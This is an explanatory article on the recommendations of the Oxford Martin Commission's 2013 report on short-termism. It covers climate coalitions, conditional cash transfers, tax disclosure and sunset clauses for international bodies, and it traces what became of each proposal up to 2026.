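# The recommendations of "Now for the Long Term", the 2013 report of the Oxford Martin Commission for Future Generations

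## The Commission, its diagnosis and its five principles

*Now for the Long Term* is a report on how governments, companies and international bodies could give more weight to the distant consequences of their decisions. The Oxford Martin Commission for Future Generations ("the Commission"), a group of 19 public figures chaired by Pascal Lamy, published it on 16 October 2013. The Oxford Martin School, a University of Oxford research centre founded by the computing writer James Martin in 2005, had convened the group a year earlier. The report argues against short-termism, which is giving too much weight to near results, such as the next election or quarterly report, at the expense of later ones. It runs to 85 pages and closes with fifteen proposals, including a climate alliance of countries, companies and cities, and cash payments for poor families.

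### Members and method

The Commission first met in Oxford on 3 September 2012. Lamy was then Director-General of the World Trade Organization, a post he left shortly before the report came out. His vice-chair was Ian Goldin, the School's director. The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, called Goldin "the driving force behind the commission".

Several of the others had held high political office: Michelle Bachelet in Chile, Trevor Manuel in South Africa, Luiz Felipe Lampreia in Brazil, Liu He in China and Chris Patten in Britain. Nandan Nilekani ran India's national identity scheme and Jean-Claude Trichet had run the European Central Bank. Amartya Sen and Nicholas Stern were the best-known economists. Martin Rees, an astronomer, and Peter Piot, who had led the UN's AIDS programme, came from the sciences. Mo Ibrahim, Roland Berger, Arianna Huffington and Lionel Barber,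 editor of the *Financial Times*, came from business and the press. The remaining members were Kishore Mahbubani, a dean in Singapore, and Julia Marton-Lefèvre, head of the International Union for Conservation of Nature. The first announcement, the Oxford Martin School's *World leaders to tackle short-termism in global decision-making* (2012), also listed a twentieth person, the former World Bank president Robert Zoellick, who is not among the final members.

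In an article for the launch, Lamy and Goldin said these people were chosen for their expertise, geographical reach and experience of leading major organisations. All of them served in a personal capacity, so Liu's signature, for example, did not commit the Chinese government.

The commissioners worked for about a year, drawing on one another's experience and on the research of more than 300 scholars connected with the School. Lamy told The Conversation that they had looked at what had and had not worked over the previous 30 years, and called this "a scientific, not a philosophical approach". He seems to have used "scientific" to mean arguing from cases. In *Sixteen Worldviews*, the reviewer Michael Marien (2014) counted 551 references in the report, many to studies by bodies such as the World Bank and the OECD.

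### Three parts and five obstacles

The executive summary sets out the argument in three parts. Part A, "Possible Futures", describes seven "megatrends" (including ageing populations, growing cities and scarcer resources) and the challenges they create. Part B, "Responsible Futures", is a history of international cooperation. The successes include the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, and the tobacco control convention, while the failures include the 2009 Copenhagen climate talks and the draining of the Aral Sea. Part C, "Practical Futures", contains the recommendations.

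Part B also contains the diagnosis. According to the Oxford Martin School's account of the launch, Lamy thought people already knew a good deal about the challenges. "What's missing is not the knowledge, it's the action," he said. The Commission named five obstacles to acting on this knowledge.

- **Institutions.** International bodies date from an earlier world and have struggled to adapt. Many more governments and organisations now have a voice, which makes agreement harder.
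- **Time.** Elections and quarterly earnings targets pull politicians and managers towards quick results.
- **Political engagement and public trust.** Young people in particular are losing interest in party politics and confidence in leaders.
- **Growing complexity.** Problems can escalate faster than anyone can solve them, and uncertainty becomes an excuse for waiting.
- **Cultural biases.** Countries find it hard to talk openly to each other and lack common values on which to build a shared ambition.

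Of the obstacles it identified, the Commission illustrated time most vividly. *'Serious and urgent' reform needed to overcome increasing business short-termism*, in Blue and Green Tomorrow, cites the report's figures that shareholders on the New York Stock Exchange kept a stock for an average of six years in 1975 and six months in 2010. The fall does not necessarily mean that long-term investors changed their behaviour. Traders who buy and sell within seconds can lower the average a lot even if every pension fund holds its shares as long as before, and the same article reports that the time to execute an order fell from 20 seconds to under one in a decade. The Commission's political example was that more than three quarters of the European Union's member states had lost their leaders since mid-2010. It took this as a sign that voters punish politicians in a crisis, which makes painful long-term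 decisions harder. That is plausible, but those were the years of the euro crisis, and voters may have been judging results.

### The fifteen proposals

Part C sets out five principles in response to the diagnosis, with proposals for each. The Commission called these proposals "illustrative" and "indicative", meaning that they are examples of how one might apply a principle, not a complete programme. This is somewhat at odds with the launch, where Lamy presented practical recommendations as what set the report apart from others of its kind.

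| Principle | Proposal | What the Commission wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Creative coalitions | C20-C30-C40 | An alliance of countries, companies and cities against climate change |
| | CyberEx | A shared early-warning platform for cyber threats |
| | Fit Cities | A network of cities against non-communicable diseases such as diabetes |
| Innovative, open and reinvigorated institutions | Decades, not Days | Independent, accountable bodies that work over long horizons |
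| | Fit for Purpose | Sunset clauses, which end an international body's mandate on a set date unless a review renews it |
| | Open up Politics | New forms of public participation and transparency |
| | Make the Numbers Count | Worldstat, a body to check the quality and use of the world's statistics |
| | Transparent Taxation | A Voluntary Taxation and Regulatory Exchange, where companies and governments would disclose tax arrangements |
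| Revalue the future | Focus Business on the Long Term | Company and financial reporting that looks past the next quarter |
| | Discounting | An end to counting people's interests for less because they are born later |
| | Invest in People | Removal of harmful subsidies on fossil fuels and farming, with the support going to the poor |
| | Measure Long-term Impact | An index of how well countries, companies and international bodies handle long-term problems |
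| Invest in younger generations | Attack Poverty at its Source | Conditional cash transfers and other social protection |
| | A Future for Youth | Youth guarantees against unemployment and underemployment |
| Establish a common platform of understanding | Shared global values | A renewed dialogue on what values the world holds in common |

In the first row, "creative coalition" is the Commission's term for a partnership of governments, companies, cities and other bodies that act together without waiting for a universal treaty.

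The sharpest practical question was about the subsidy proposal. Stewart Patrick, a specialist in international institutions at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) in New York, reviewed the report in CFR's *Looking Past the Inbox* (2013). He liked much of it, especially Part C, but asked how anyone would persuade India's parliament to abolish farm subsidies on which peasant communities depend. He thought the report lacked an account of how to change political incentives so that leaders gain from taking the long view. The Commission partly answered this by proposing that the savings go to the poor through targeted payments, which would give families who receive them less reason to defend the subsidies. But the politicians voting on abolition still might not gain from it.

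### Cash transfers

Those targeted payments are also relevant to the fourth principle, investment in younger generations. In a conditional cash transfer programme, the state regularly pays poor families, provided that they do certain things for their children, such as keeping them in school. The money relieves poverty now, and the conditions are meant to reduce it later, because a child who stays in school and in good health should earn more as an adult and so not need the payments for their own children. Mexico began the first well-known programme of this kind, Progresa, in 1997.

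Brazil's version, Bolsa Família, dates from 2003. *Perceptions of Brazil's Bolsa Família cash transfer programme* briefly describes its rules. The programme covered pregnant women and poor families with a child under 18. Families with a monthly income of roughly 16 to 33 US dollars per person had to have their children vaccinated, take them to health checks and send them to school. Poorer families received money with no conditions, so even the model case was only partly conditional.

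The Commission cited evidence from Brazil, South Africa and Mexico that transfers can reduce child poverty. But it made the more ambitious claim that transfers stop poverty from passing from parents to children, which cannot be tested until the children grow up.

Results of this sort now exist, and the most favourable comes from Chile. In *The Long-Run and Intergenerational Effects of Conditional Cash Transfers*, Lucas, McEwan and Torres Irribarra (2025) studied grants to indigenous Chileans. They compared people whose year of birth gave them more or less exposure to the grants, as well as adults who never had access, and controlled for whatever people born in the same year and community have in common. They classified people by the grants they could expect, whether or not they received them, to guard against comparing keen families with reluctant ones. The groups with the greatest exposure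 stayed in school longer, learned more in each year there and earned 20 percent more as adults. The children of exposed mothers got better test scores and grades, and their households drew less on means-tested benefits. These effects on the second generation matter most for the Commission's claim.

The evidence for Brazil is less clear. In *The Long-Run Effects of Conditional Cash Transfers*, Laguinge, Gasparini and Neidhöfer (2025) found that Bolsa Família raised the education and earnings of former child beneficiaries, but they had to combine separate samples because they had no survey that followed the same children into adulthood.

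*Brazilian conditional cash transfer programme's impact on youth human capital outcomes*, which did have such a survey, found much less. It used data on 2,743 people born in the city of Pelotas in 2004, and matched those whose families had received Bolsa Família with others whose recorded circumstances made them about equally likely to receive it. At age 18, the share neither studying nor working differed by one percentage point between the two groups, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4 points lower to 6 points higher. Smoking, binge drinking and violent crime showed no significant difference either. There was weak evidence of less drug use (7 points lower) and of more pupils repeating a year (7 points higher). More repeated years would be a problem for a programme that works through schooling.

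These findings conflict less than they seem to. Eighteen is too young to measure much of anyone's earnings, and matching cannot correct for unrecorded hardships, which would make the programme look worse than it is. Still, the Pelotas data are a reason not to assume that the Chilean result applies to every programme. Effects on small children are also mixed. *Brazil's Bolsa Família conditional cash transfer and child malnutrition* found that, among 3.1 million Brazilian children, recipients had 17 percent lower odds of stunting (being too short for their age) but 19 percent higher odds of wasting (being too thin for their height).

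### Youth guarantees

The second proposal for young people is a youth guarantee, under which a government undertakes to have a job or training opportunity ready for every young person who needs one. According to Marien, the Commission had in mind people aged about 15 to 29. Its models were programmes in Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden that ease the move from education into work. The argument for acting early is that long unemployment leaves young people with what the Commission called "scars", damage that continues after they find work. If that is right, training someone at 19 may cost less than supporting them for years later.

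It is hard to tell whether large public programmes deliver this. De Kluis (2026) reports in *EU mist zicht op kwetsbare jongeren ondanks miljardensteun*, an article in a Dutch magazine for public officials, that the European Union has put nearly €25 billion since 2014 into helping young people find work. Youth unemployment has fallen in recent years, but the European Court of Auditors warned that there is too little information to tell whether the spending leads to lasting employment. The auditors were most concerned about a growing group of young people who neither work nor study and whom the authorities have lost track of.

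Their warning covers youth-employment measures in general, but it applies especially to guarantees, because an employment office can make an offer only to someone it can find. People who have stopped looking for work are also no longer counted as unemployed, so the unemployment rate can fall while the group most likely to suffer lasting harm grows.

### Shared values and Patrick's objection

The fifth principle has a single proposal, the least concrete of the fifteen. The Commission argued that the lack of a "collective vision for society" makes it harder for the world to deal with its problems, and urged a new dialogue on shared global values, building on texts such as the UN Charter. The executive summary does not list the values or name a forum for the dialogue. *Leave the Short Term at the Door* (2012), the Oxford Martin School's account of the Commission's first meeting, had already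 raised the question of whether the world needs a common set of values to move such discussions forward. In the launch press release, reprinted by the Dutch business site Duurzaam Ondernemen, Lamy went further: "We urge leaders to establish shared global values."

Patrick's review for CFR called this naive. Governments disagree about whether a state may censor the internet to keep society stable, and about when, if ever, outsiders may intervene to protect civilians. Patrick thought the Commission treated such differences as a kind of misunderstanding that enough dialogue would clear up, and allowed that dialogue might work, but only after a long time. Patrick also objected that governments have conflicting interests. Reform of the UN Security Council sets rising powers against satisfied ones, and climate talks are about who bears the cost, so governments could agree on every value and still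 be in conflict.

The Commission's own account of past successes gives Patrick some support. In Part B it explained the Montreal Protocol and the European single market by countries' mutual interests, without appealing to a common vision of society. But it also counted the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights among the successes, and could cite it to show that very different states can at least agree on a text. Marien was much more sympathetic to the aim, but still compared the task to herding cats and expected any universal agenda to meet suspicion in the United States. On balance, Patrick's objection seems right about the order of events, since cooperation on a particular problem has often come before a common vision. The other four principles also do not depend on the fifth.

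### The absent young, and the first year

The Commission had no young members, although it wanted to invest in the young and worried about their retreat from politics. Angus Hanton of the Intergenerational Foundation, a British group that campaigns for fairness between generations, made this point after attending the launch, and described the membership as weighted towards the "great and the good". The selection criteria explain this, since few people have led a major national or international organisation by the age of 30. Hanton credited the Commission with taking evidence more widely, including from Peter Davies, the Welsh commissioner for sustainable futures, and from the World Future Council, which campaigns for the interests of future generations.

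Audience members also asked why this report would not be ignored, as so many others had been. The Commissioners replied that people were fed up with the lack of progress on climate change, and promised to present their ideas at events around the world. A year later, the Oxford Martin School's *Taking action now, for the long term* (2014) reported 34 such events and more than a million online visits to the Commission's report. By then the School had narrowed its own efforts to four of the fifteen proposals: Worldstat, C20-C30-C40, the long-term impact index and Fit Cities.

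## Voluntary coalitions and exchanges for climate, health, cyber security and tax

Four of the Commission's proposals rely on voluntary participation. Three of them, C20-C30-C40, Fit Cities and CyberEx, are creative coalitions. The fourth, the Voluntary Taxation and Regulatory Exchange ("the tax exchange"), applies a similar method to company taxation.

In *Addressing the Global Governance Deficit*, an article for HuffPost, the Commission argued that countries already willing to act should go first, together with willing cities and businesses. They would set targets that outsiders can measure and share information about what works. If results improved, people would regain faith in international cooperation, and governments would become more willing to hand powers to international bodies. The Commission therefore saw its coalitions partly as a route to treaties, and hoped that the tax and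 cyber platforms in particular would make global agreements easier to reach.

The last step is the most doubtful, because a coalition that cut emissions without a treaty might restore trust in the United Nations, but it might equally persuade governments that they can manage without treaties.

### C20-C30-C40

The cities already had an organisation, C40, which grew out of a meeting in London in October 2005. The mayor, Ken Livingstone, had invited representatives of 18 large cities, who called the meeting the "C20" (C40, 2026).

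Accounts differ on which 20 countries would be included. The Oxford Martin School referred to the G20 at the launch, as did the Council on Foreign Relations, which also described the companies as thirty of the world's largest. The Conversation's *Think long-term to address world's biggest problems* does not specify which 20 countries. At a C40 summit in Johannesburg in early 2014, commissioner Trevor Manuel proposed 20 "systemically significant" countries, 43 cities and 30 companies, which "could be the biggest emitters", according to Engineering News' *Recommendations to foster greener environments* (2014).

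The G20's fixed membership includes large oil exporters, so a coalition of the whole G20 would need the consent of governments with strong reasons to refuse. Manuel's wording would let the organisers pick willing countries instead.

The coalition was to work on energy-efficient buildings, on getting efficient vehicles to market faster and on tracking emissions. These tasks suit a mixed membership because cities often control building permits and buy large fleets of buses, while national governments set vehicle standards. A manufacturer might invest in a cleaner bus sooner if it knew that forty cities planned to buy it.

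In July 2014 Lamy chaired a meeting in Oxford to start the coalition and build momentum for the UN climate summit in Paris in December 2015. The Oxford Martin School's *Leaders on climate action meet to discuss proposed new coalition* (2014) lists several participants. Mark Watts, the executive director of C40, represented cities. Peter Bakker of the World Business Council for Sustainable Development and Mark Moody-Stuart of the Foundation for the UN Global Compact came from business networks. Yvo de Boer led the Global Green Growth Institute, and Shyam Saran had been India's chief climate negotiator. Connie Hedegaard, the European commissioner for climate action, was the only one of the six then holding executive office.

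Three months later the C40 network and the World Business Council strongly supported the idea and were discussing a study of what the coalition should do first. The Oxford Martin School was still approaching national representatives about which countries might join, and no later steps were reported. *Ideas into Action*, the School's review of its first ten years, has a page on the Commission that mentions no coalition. C20-C30-C40 seems never to have formed, apparently because it lacked participating countries.

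Competition from a larger coalition may have contributed. In September 2014, on the eve of a UN climate summit in New York, 73 national governments and more than 1,000 companies and investors declared support for a price on carbon. The World Bank's *73 Countries and More Than 1,000 Companies and Investors Support a Price* (2014) also announced a Carbon Pricing Leadership Coalition. There is no sign that this grew out of the Commission's proposal, but it brought governments and companies together on a much larger scale. It also required little of them at first, since a government can express support for a carbon price without introducing one.

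*An output-based assessment of non-state climate actions* (2016) noted how little systematic knowledge there was about the performance of cities, companies and investors. It examined 52 initiatives launched at the New York summit and checked whether each had produced relevant outputs, which is easier to establish than whether emissions fell.

### Free riding, and coalitions with a penalty

A voluntary climate coalition has to cope with free riding, because a country pays the whole cost of cutting its emissions but shares the benefit with every other country.

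Suppose each of ten equal countries can make an emissions cut that costs it $40 million and prevents $100 million of climate damage, $10 million in each country. A country that acts alone loses $30 million. If all ten act, each pays $40 million and avoids $100 million of damage, which leaves it $60 million better off. But a country that drops out while the other nine continue pays nothing and still avoids $90 million of damage. Every member therefore has a reason to leave, even though all of them prefer full cooperation to none.

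Some measures on the C20-C30-C40 list avoid this problem. Insulating a building, for example, cuts emissions and also lowers the heating bill, so it can pay for itself. A coalition can help its members find such measures, but it has much less to offer when cutting emissions requires a real sacrifice.

The economist William Nordhaus (2015) concluded that the most promising remedy is a "climate club" that penalizes countries that stay outside. He pointed out that successful international clubs, such as military alliances and the trade system, charge dues but give members benefits that outsiders do not get. In the example above, any penalty of more than $30 million would make staying cheaper than leaving.

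*Building a Climate Coalition* (2025), from the Global Climate Policy Project at Harvard and MIT, develops this idea into a detailed plan for heavy industry. Coalition members would agree on a carbon price floor, a minimum charge for each tonne of carbon dioxide, for steel, aluminium, cement and fertiliser. These four industries together produce more than 20 percent of global carbon emissions. Members would also put a matching charge on imports from non-members.

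If making a tonne of steel emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide, a carbon price of $50 a tonne means that a steelmaker in a member country pays its own government $100 per tonne of steel. The importing country charges the same $100 at the border on such steel from a country without a carbon price, and keeps the money. The exporting country could collect that $100 itself if it joined. Poorer countries would also get finance, technology and better market access. In one version, their minimum carbon price would start at $25, compared with $50 for upper-middle-income countries and $75 for rich ones.

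A border charge applies only to traded goods, so a country that uses most of the steel and cement it makes loses little by staying out.

The project modelled the plan in 2025, and again with different members and newer data in the Global Climate Policy Project's *Putting Climate Coalitions into Practice* (2026).

| | 2025 estimate | 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed members | The EU and 21 countries, including China, India, Brazil and several African exporters | The EU and 17 countries, including China, Brazil and Canada but not India |
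| Emission cuts compared with current policies | About 7 times as large | About 15 times as large |
| Cut as a share of global greenhouse gas emissions | 1.5 percent | 1.1 percent |
| Yearly revenue | Nearly $200 billion | About $145 billion |
| Rise in steel price | 4 percent | 0.6 to 1.4 percent |
| Rise in aluminium price | 11 percent | 2.6 to 3.0 percent |
| Rise in cement price | 5 percent | 3.0 to 3.1 percent |
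| Rise in fertiliser price | 10 to 13 percent | 3.5 to 4.2 percent |
| Fall in members' output | Less than 2 percent | At most 2.5 percent |

The "7 times" and "15 times" figures are easy to misread because they depend partly on how little current policies achieve. The multiple doubled even though the coalition's share of global emissions fell. The 2025 baseline assumed that countries outside Europe would either not carry out their planned carbon pricing or keep giving companies many free permits, and the project acknowledged that this may understate the cuts already on the way. The share of global emissions is a better guide. It is substantial (the 2025 figure equals Canada's total emissions) but a modest part of the problem. Both estimates also assume that the members join, so they do not show that China, for example, would accept a price floor.

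Agreeing on a floor is also hard because official carbon prices don't accurately measure what companies pay. The 2026 study found a gap of $75 per tonne between the official carbon prices that apply to steel in the European Union and China, but allowing for free permits and other features of the two systems reduced the gap to about $35. The researchers proposed that members compare this adjusted cost, the "effective carbon cost", which would let countries keep different systems as long as the burden on companies was similar.

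Brazil put the 2025 plan on the agenda of COP30, the UN climate summit it hosted in Belém that November, according to the Global Climate Policy Project. The result was a looser arrangement, the Open Coalition on Compliance Carbon Markets, which seventeen countries and the EU endorsed. Compliance markets are those in which the law obliges companies to take part. According to ICAP's *EU, Brazil, and China formally launch Open Coalition on Compliance Carbon Markets* (2026), any country with a nationwide scheme may join, including one with a carbon tax, while regions and cities with their own schemes may only observe. The coalition's first tasks are better measurement of emissions, common accounting methods and the use of carbon credits.

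The coalition met in Wuhan in September 2026 to adopt a work plan up to 2030. The World Resources Institute (WRI, 2026) attended as an observer and called for more developing countries to take part. At the next UN summit, in Antalya in November, Indonesia and South Korea joined. Zhang and Wang (2026) put the total at 13 members and 34 observers in *碳排放权交易市场开放联盟通过《COP31宣言》*, a report for China's Xinhua news agency.

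The Open Coalition's announced work doesn't include a common price floor or a joint border charge. In that respect it is closer to the Commission's model of willing countries sharing information than to the plan from Harvard and MIT. But since January 2026 the EU has separately charged importers for the emissions embedded in certain goods, which gives exporting countries a practical reason to have their own carbon prices recognised.

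### CHAMP

The Commission's other main idea for climate, bringing national governments and cities together, has a closer modern counterpart in the Coalition for High Ambition Multilevel Partnerships (CHAMP). The hosts of the 2023 UN climate summit in Dubai launched it with support from several city networks, including C40. By May 2026, 77 countries and the EU had endorsed it, according to Cities and Regions' *Coalition for High Ambition Multilevel Partnerships (CHAMP) for Climate Action*. CHAMP does not have companies as members, and there is no evidence that the Commission's report inspired it.

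Governments that endorse CHAMP promise to consult cities and regions on their national climate plans and to take local investment needs into account, according to CHAMP's *Summary of Activities 2024*. This approach largely avoids free riding, because consulting a mayor takes little time or money and most of the benefit stays in the country. But a government can keep the promise without cutting any emissions.

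Early results look good. *CHAMP in 2025*, a report by the Global Covenant of Mayors, a CHAMP partner, says that four out of five national climate plans now mention local or regional governments and nearly two thirds treat them as partners. These figures do not show that the pledge caused the change. Only about half of the plans came from countries that had endorsed CHAMP, so even if all of those plans mentioned local or regional governments, at least three in five of the others must have done so too.

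In June 2026 CHAMP gained a secretariat, a steering group of nine countries and a plan to carry out the pledge. WRI's *CHAMP Coalition, Led by Brazil and Germany, Launches Steering Group* also reports a new council of mayors, governors and other local leaders, chaired by Anne Hidalgo, the former mayor of Paris. C40's *Cities, regions, countries take climate cooperation to the next level* (2026) describes the council as the first formal role for local leaders in the coalition's decisions. C20-C30-C40 would have made cities full members from the start.

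### Fit Cities and CyberEx

Fit Cities, the proposed network to fight non-communicable diseases, would include city and public health authorities, civil society groups, and companies that sell food, soft drinks and alcohol.

There is a case for inviting the companies, because they decide how much sugar goes into a drink and how large a portion is, and they can change these faster than a city can change its residents' habits. But they profit from some of the products that cause the diseases. This conflict of interest is probably sharpest for alcohol. A food company can replace a sugary product with a healthier one and keep the customer, whereas a brewer whose customers drink less will usually sell less. The tobacco control convention, one of the Commission's success stories, requires governments to protect their health policies from the tobacco industry's interests. Fit Cities could have adopted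 a milder rule, under which companies help to meet the targets but have no say in setting them.

The network did not get far enough to test this. Peter Piot led talks with Boris Johnson, then Mayor of London, about a meeting of mayors in the city. In October 2014, staff from the Oxford Martin School and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine were still discussing the meeting with Johnson's health officials. The network does not seem to have launched.

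CyberEx was to be an early-warning platform for governments, companies and individual users. Anyone who detected an attack would report it, and the others could protect themselves before it reached them. The Conversation described it as an independent service open to everyone.

Here too, the risks and benefits fall on different people. A bank that reports a break-in helps other banks but may alarm its own customers, while a bank that reports nothing can still read everyone else's warnings. In an open service, attackers could read them too. A closed group whose members must contribute to see the reports would deal with both problems, but it would no longer be the open service that The Conversation described.

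CyberEx was not among the four proposals that the School took further. The School had a Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, but it has a different purpose, which is to help each country judge how well prepared it is and decide what to improve.

### The tax exchange

Multinational companies can lower their tax bills by moving profits on paper to countries with lower taxes. Suppose a company makes $100 million of profit in country A, which taxes profits at 25 percent, so it would owe $25 million. Instead, it transfers ownership of its brand to a five-person subsidiary in country B, and the business in A pays that subsidiary $80 million a year to use the name. Country B's normal rate is 20 percent, but its tax office has privately agreed to charge this company 5 percent. The company now pays $5 million in A (25 percent of the remaining $20 million) and $4 million in B. Its total bill has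 fallen from $25 million to $9 million, although it makes and sells the same things as before.

The $80 million is a transfer price, which is the price one part of a company charges another. Country B's private agreement is a preferential tax ruling. Goldin (2013), in *Report calls on business to take responsibility and think long-term*, wrote in the *Guardian* that the tax exchange would put pressure on companies to disclose their tax planning and transfer pricing, and on governments to reveal their preferential rulings. Country A needs to know about both the payment and the ruling, because if it knew only about the payment, it might assume that B was taxing the money at 20 percent.

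One objection is that those with the most to hide will not volunteer. Richard Murphy, a British accountant and tax campaigner, had raised it against a different scheme a few months before the Commission reported. Two tax experts had suggested that multinationals might voluntarily publish their figures for each country where they operate. Murphy replied, in Tax Research UK's *Voluntary country-by-country reporting is about as useful as a chocolate screwdriver* (2013), that companies would declare their tax havens "immaterial" and leave them out, and that the result would be "a PR exercise delivering nothing of benefit to anyone".

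Voluntary disclosure could still work if silence looked bad. Once most large companies had published their tax arrangements, the public might assume the worst of the rest, and some of those would then publish too. But this depends on outsiders being able to tell whether a disclosure is complete. In Murphy's scenario, a company gets credit for openness while omitting the one country that matters. The objection is at least as strong for governments, since country B attracts business because its ruling is private.

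Governments soon made such exchanges of tax information compulsory. Goldin had presented the exchange as a way to reinforce an OECD and G20 plan against profit shifting, which already existed when the Commission reported. The final version of that plan, in 2015, covered both halves of the Commission's proposal. Multinationals with yearly revenue of at least €750 million must report their profits, taxes and employees in each country, and tax authorities must tell one another about certain rulings. In the example, country A would learn that five people in B had apparently earned $80 million, and that B had agreed to tax that sum at 5 percent.

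*Tax avoidance*, a study for the accountancy body ICAEW, notes that these reports go to tax authorities, unlike the tax strategies that large companies publish. Campaigners wanted more disclosure, and ICRICT (2015), an independent commission on international company taxation, urged all states to tell the public about the tax incentives they give multinationals. A 2021 EU directive goes part of the way by requiring large multinationals to publish figures for each EU country and for places on the EU's list of uncooperative tax jurisdictions. Many of the first reports are due by the end of 2026. Companies may combine most of the rest of the world into a single figure, which can still hide a tax haven that is not on the list, much as Murphy feared.

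Disclosure alone does not make profit shifting illegal or unprofitable. ICRICT therefore also called for a minimum rate of company tax, and in 2021 more than 130 countries and territories agreed on a 15 percent minimum for large multinationals. In the example, the company would owe a further 10 percent, or $8 million, on the $80 million in country B. (This ignores an allowance for staff and buildings.) It would pay $17 million in total, so shifting its profits would save it $8 million instead of $16 million.

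The minimum tax deals with unwilling countries much as a carbon border charge does. If B does not collect the extra $8 million, the country where the company is headquartered can collect it, so B gains little by refusing. The Global Climate Policy Project cites minimum company taxes as an example of how reciprocity makes agreements last.

That safeguard weakened in January 2026, when the countries negotiating through the OECD agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from the top-up taxes that other countries charge on profits earned elsewhere. The argument was that the United States has its own minimum tax. Country B may still tax an American company's local profits up to 15 percent, but it has less reason to do so if no other country will collect the money instead.

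Governments are negotiating a UN convention on international tax cooperation. Developing countries pressed for it because they wanted tax rules made in a forum where every state has an equal vote. The United States left the talks in February 2025. The remaining countries are due to submit a final text to the General Assembly in 2027, along with separate agreements on taxing cross-border services and settling tax disputes.

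## Reviewing international institutions and representing future generations

The Commission wanted governments to reform existing international bodies, mainly through sunset clauses. A sunset clause gives an organisation a fixed term, such as ten years. Before the term ends, reviewers examine whether the organisation's task still matters and what it has achieved. The members can then renew the mandate, change it or let the organisation close.

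Most international bodies last until their members agree to close them, so a body survives if its members disagree or never consider the question. Under a sunset clause, a body closes on a set date unless its members agree to renew it, so its supporters have to make a case for keeping it.

### Do international bodies ever close?

In its HuffPost article, the Commission complained of an "inefficient and confusing amalgam of overlapping mandates". It wanted international bodies closed if they had finished their work or could not adapt, so that their money could go to better uses. *Rethinking International Institutions*, an article by members of the Commission in Ethiopian Business Review, describes a vicious circle in which governments neglect international bodies because they see them as inefficient and opaque. The bodies then lose money and legitimacy, which makes them even less effective.

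The HuffPost article also claims that "not one agency has been closed down" since the founding of the UN, and the other article extends this to every multilateral institution since the Second World War. Both claims are wrong. The International Refugee Organization, a UN agency that resettled people displaced by the war, closed in 1952. The Western European Union, a defence organisation, closed in 2011. The European Coal and Steel Community even had a kind of sunset clause, because its founding treaty ran for fifty years. The treaty expired in 2002, and by then other European institutions could take over the Community's work. The weaker claim that large UN agencies rarely close is easier to defend, and it is enough for the Commission's argument.

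The refugee organisation's successor is a less encouraging example. The General Assembly gave the UN High Commissioner for Refugees a three-year term from 1951, then renewed it for five years at a time until 2003, when it removed the time limit. The obvious reason for the renewals is that there were always more refugees to help, but a threat of closure probably also loses its force once everyone expects renewal.

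### New bodies and existing ones

The Commissioners were inconsistent about which bodies should have sunset clauses. Lamy and Goldin wrote of "all" publicly funded international institutions, while Marien summarised the recommendation as covering "most" of them. Hanton reported that Lamy proposed a clause for each new UN body at the launch, and that the Commissioners wanted to "retire" some older ones.

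The founders of a new body can write an expiry date into its statute before anyone's job or medicine depends on it. Adding one to an existing body requires its members' consent, and how much depends on how the body was created. If the General Assembly created a fund by resolution, it can change the fund by passing another. Amending the UN Charter requires the approval of two thirds of the member states, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. So the institutions whose arrangements the Commission thought most out of date are also the hardest to put on a fixed term.

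### Vetoes and long horizons

If renewal requires unanimity, or if some members have a veto, an expiry date lets a single state close a body that nearly every other member wants to keep. This happened to the panel of experts that had monitored the UN's sanctions against North Korea since 2009, under a mandate that the Security Council renewed every year. In March 2024 thirteen of the Council's fifteen members voted to renew it, but China abstained and Russia used its veto. The panel stopped work at the end of April, although the sanctions stayed in force. If its mandate had been open-ended, Russia would have needed a new resolution to end it, which the United States, Britain or France could have vetoed.

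Careful drafting can reduce this danger. Members could, for instance, renew a mandate by a two-thirds vote or extend it automatically for a year while they negotiate.

Expiry dates can themselves encourage short-termism. United Nations University argues that problems such as climate change and nuclear proliferation need institutions that can "deliver across time". A health agency with two years left on its mandate will struggle to hire people for a five-year programme, and a manufacturer may not trust its promise to buy a vaccine in ten years. Longer terms would help, but a review held only once in fifty years would put little pressure on an institution to perform well.

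One solution is to separate review from expiry, so that reviewers report every five years but the body closes only after, say, two bad reports in a row. This would arguably serve the Commission's purpose, because the stated aim of the clauses in the executive summary (reprinted by the Catholic movement ICMICA-MIIC) is "regular review of accomplishments and mandates".

### Voting power and Patrick's objections

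The Commission also hoped that the prospect of closure would lead institutions to redistribute power. It objected that countries with a shrinking share of the world economy keep votes that date from the 1940s. It thought that parallel committee meetings favour countries with large teams of experts, because small delegations cannot attend them all. It argued that, to survive, institutions should give more weight to China, India and Brazil, and to countries such as Nigeria and Indonesia. Hanton reports that Lamy's example was India's absence from the Security Council, and that the Commission wanted a larger group of countries, perhaps a G30, to take part in international decisions.

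An international institution's members decide how its votes are divided, and those with too many usually have to agree to lose some. At the International Monetary Fund, major changes need 85 percent of the votes, so the United States, with about 16 percent, can block them alone. In 2010 the members agreed to shift some voting power to emerging economies, but the change took effect only in 2016 because the US Congress held it up. A sunset clause would have helped only if Congress had feared losing the Fund more than it disliked the reform.

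This is an example of Patrick's complaint, in his CFR review, that the Commission ignored rival national interests. He also objected that the report never used the word "sovereignty", although governments' wish to protect their freedom of action is among the biggest obstacles to cooperation. His other objection was that the report did not explain who would lead. Great powers have usually built the international order, as the United States did in the 1940s, and Patrick wondered which country would do so during America's relative decline.

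The Commission partly answers the point about sovereignty in a HuffPost article written after the report. It accepts that treaties and institutions depend on sovereign states, which "can opt in or out", and that only catastrophes such as world wars have so far produced enough political energy to overcome this. It also addresses rival interests, arguing that trade and climate talks had stalled for a decade because countries could not agree on whether emerging economies should have the obligations of rich countries or poor ones.

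These remarks are sensible, but they make the proposals look less likely to succeed, since no catastrophe was pushing governments to adopt them. Patrick was a little unfair about leadership. Marien's summary shows that the report did discuss it, with examples such as Nelson Mandela and Gro Harlem Brundtland, who helped bring about the tobacco control convention. But these are individual leaders, and Patrick was asking about countries.

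### The UN80 review

Sunset clauses were not among the four proposals that the Oxford Martin School took further. The UN has since begun its own review of mandates as part of UN80, a reform programme that Secretary-General António Guterres launched in 2025, the organisation's eightieth year. The UN has thousands of mandates, which are usually tasks such as writing a yearly report.

The UN General Assembly set the rules in *Mandate creation, implementation and review for an efficient and effective United Nations* (2026), a resolution of 31 March. The resolution passed by 168 votes to 4, with Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Russia against, according to UN India's *UN General Assembly adopts landmark resolution* (2026).

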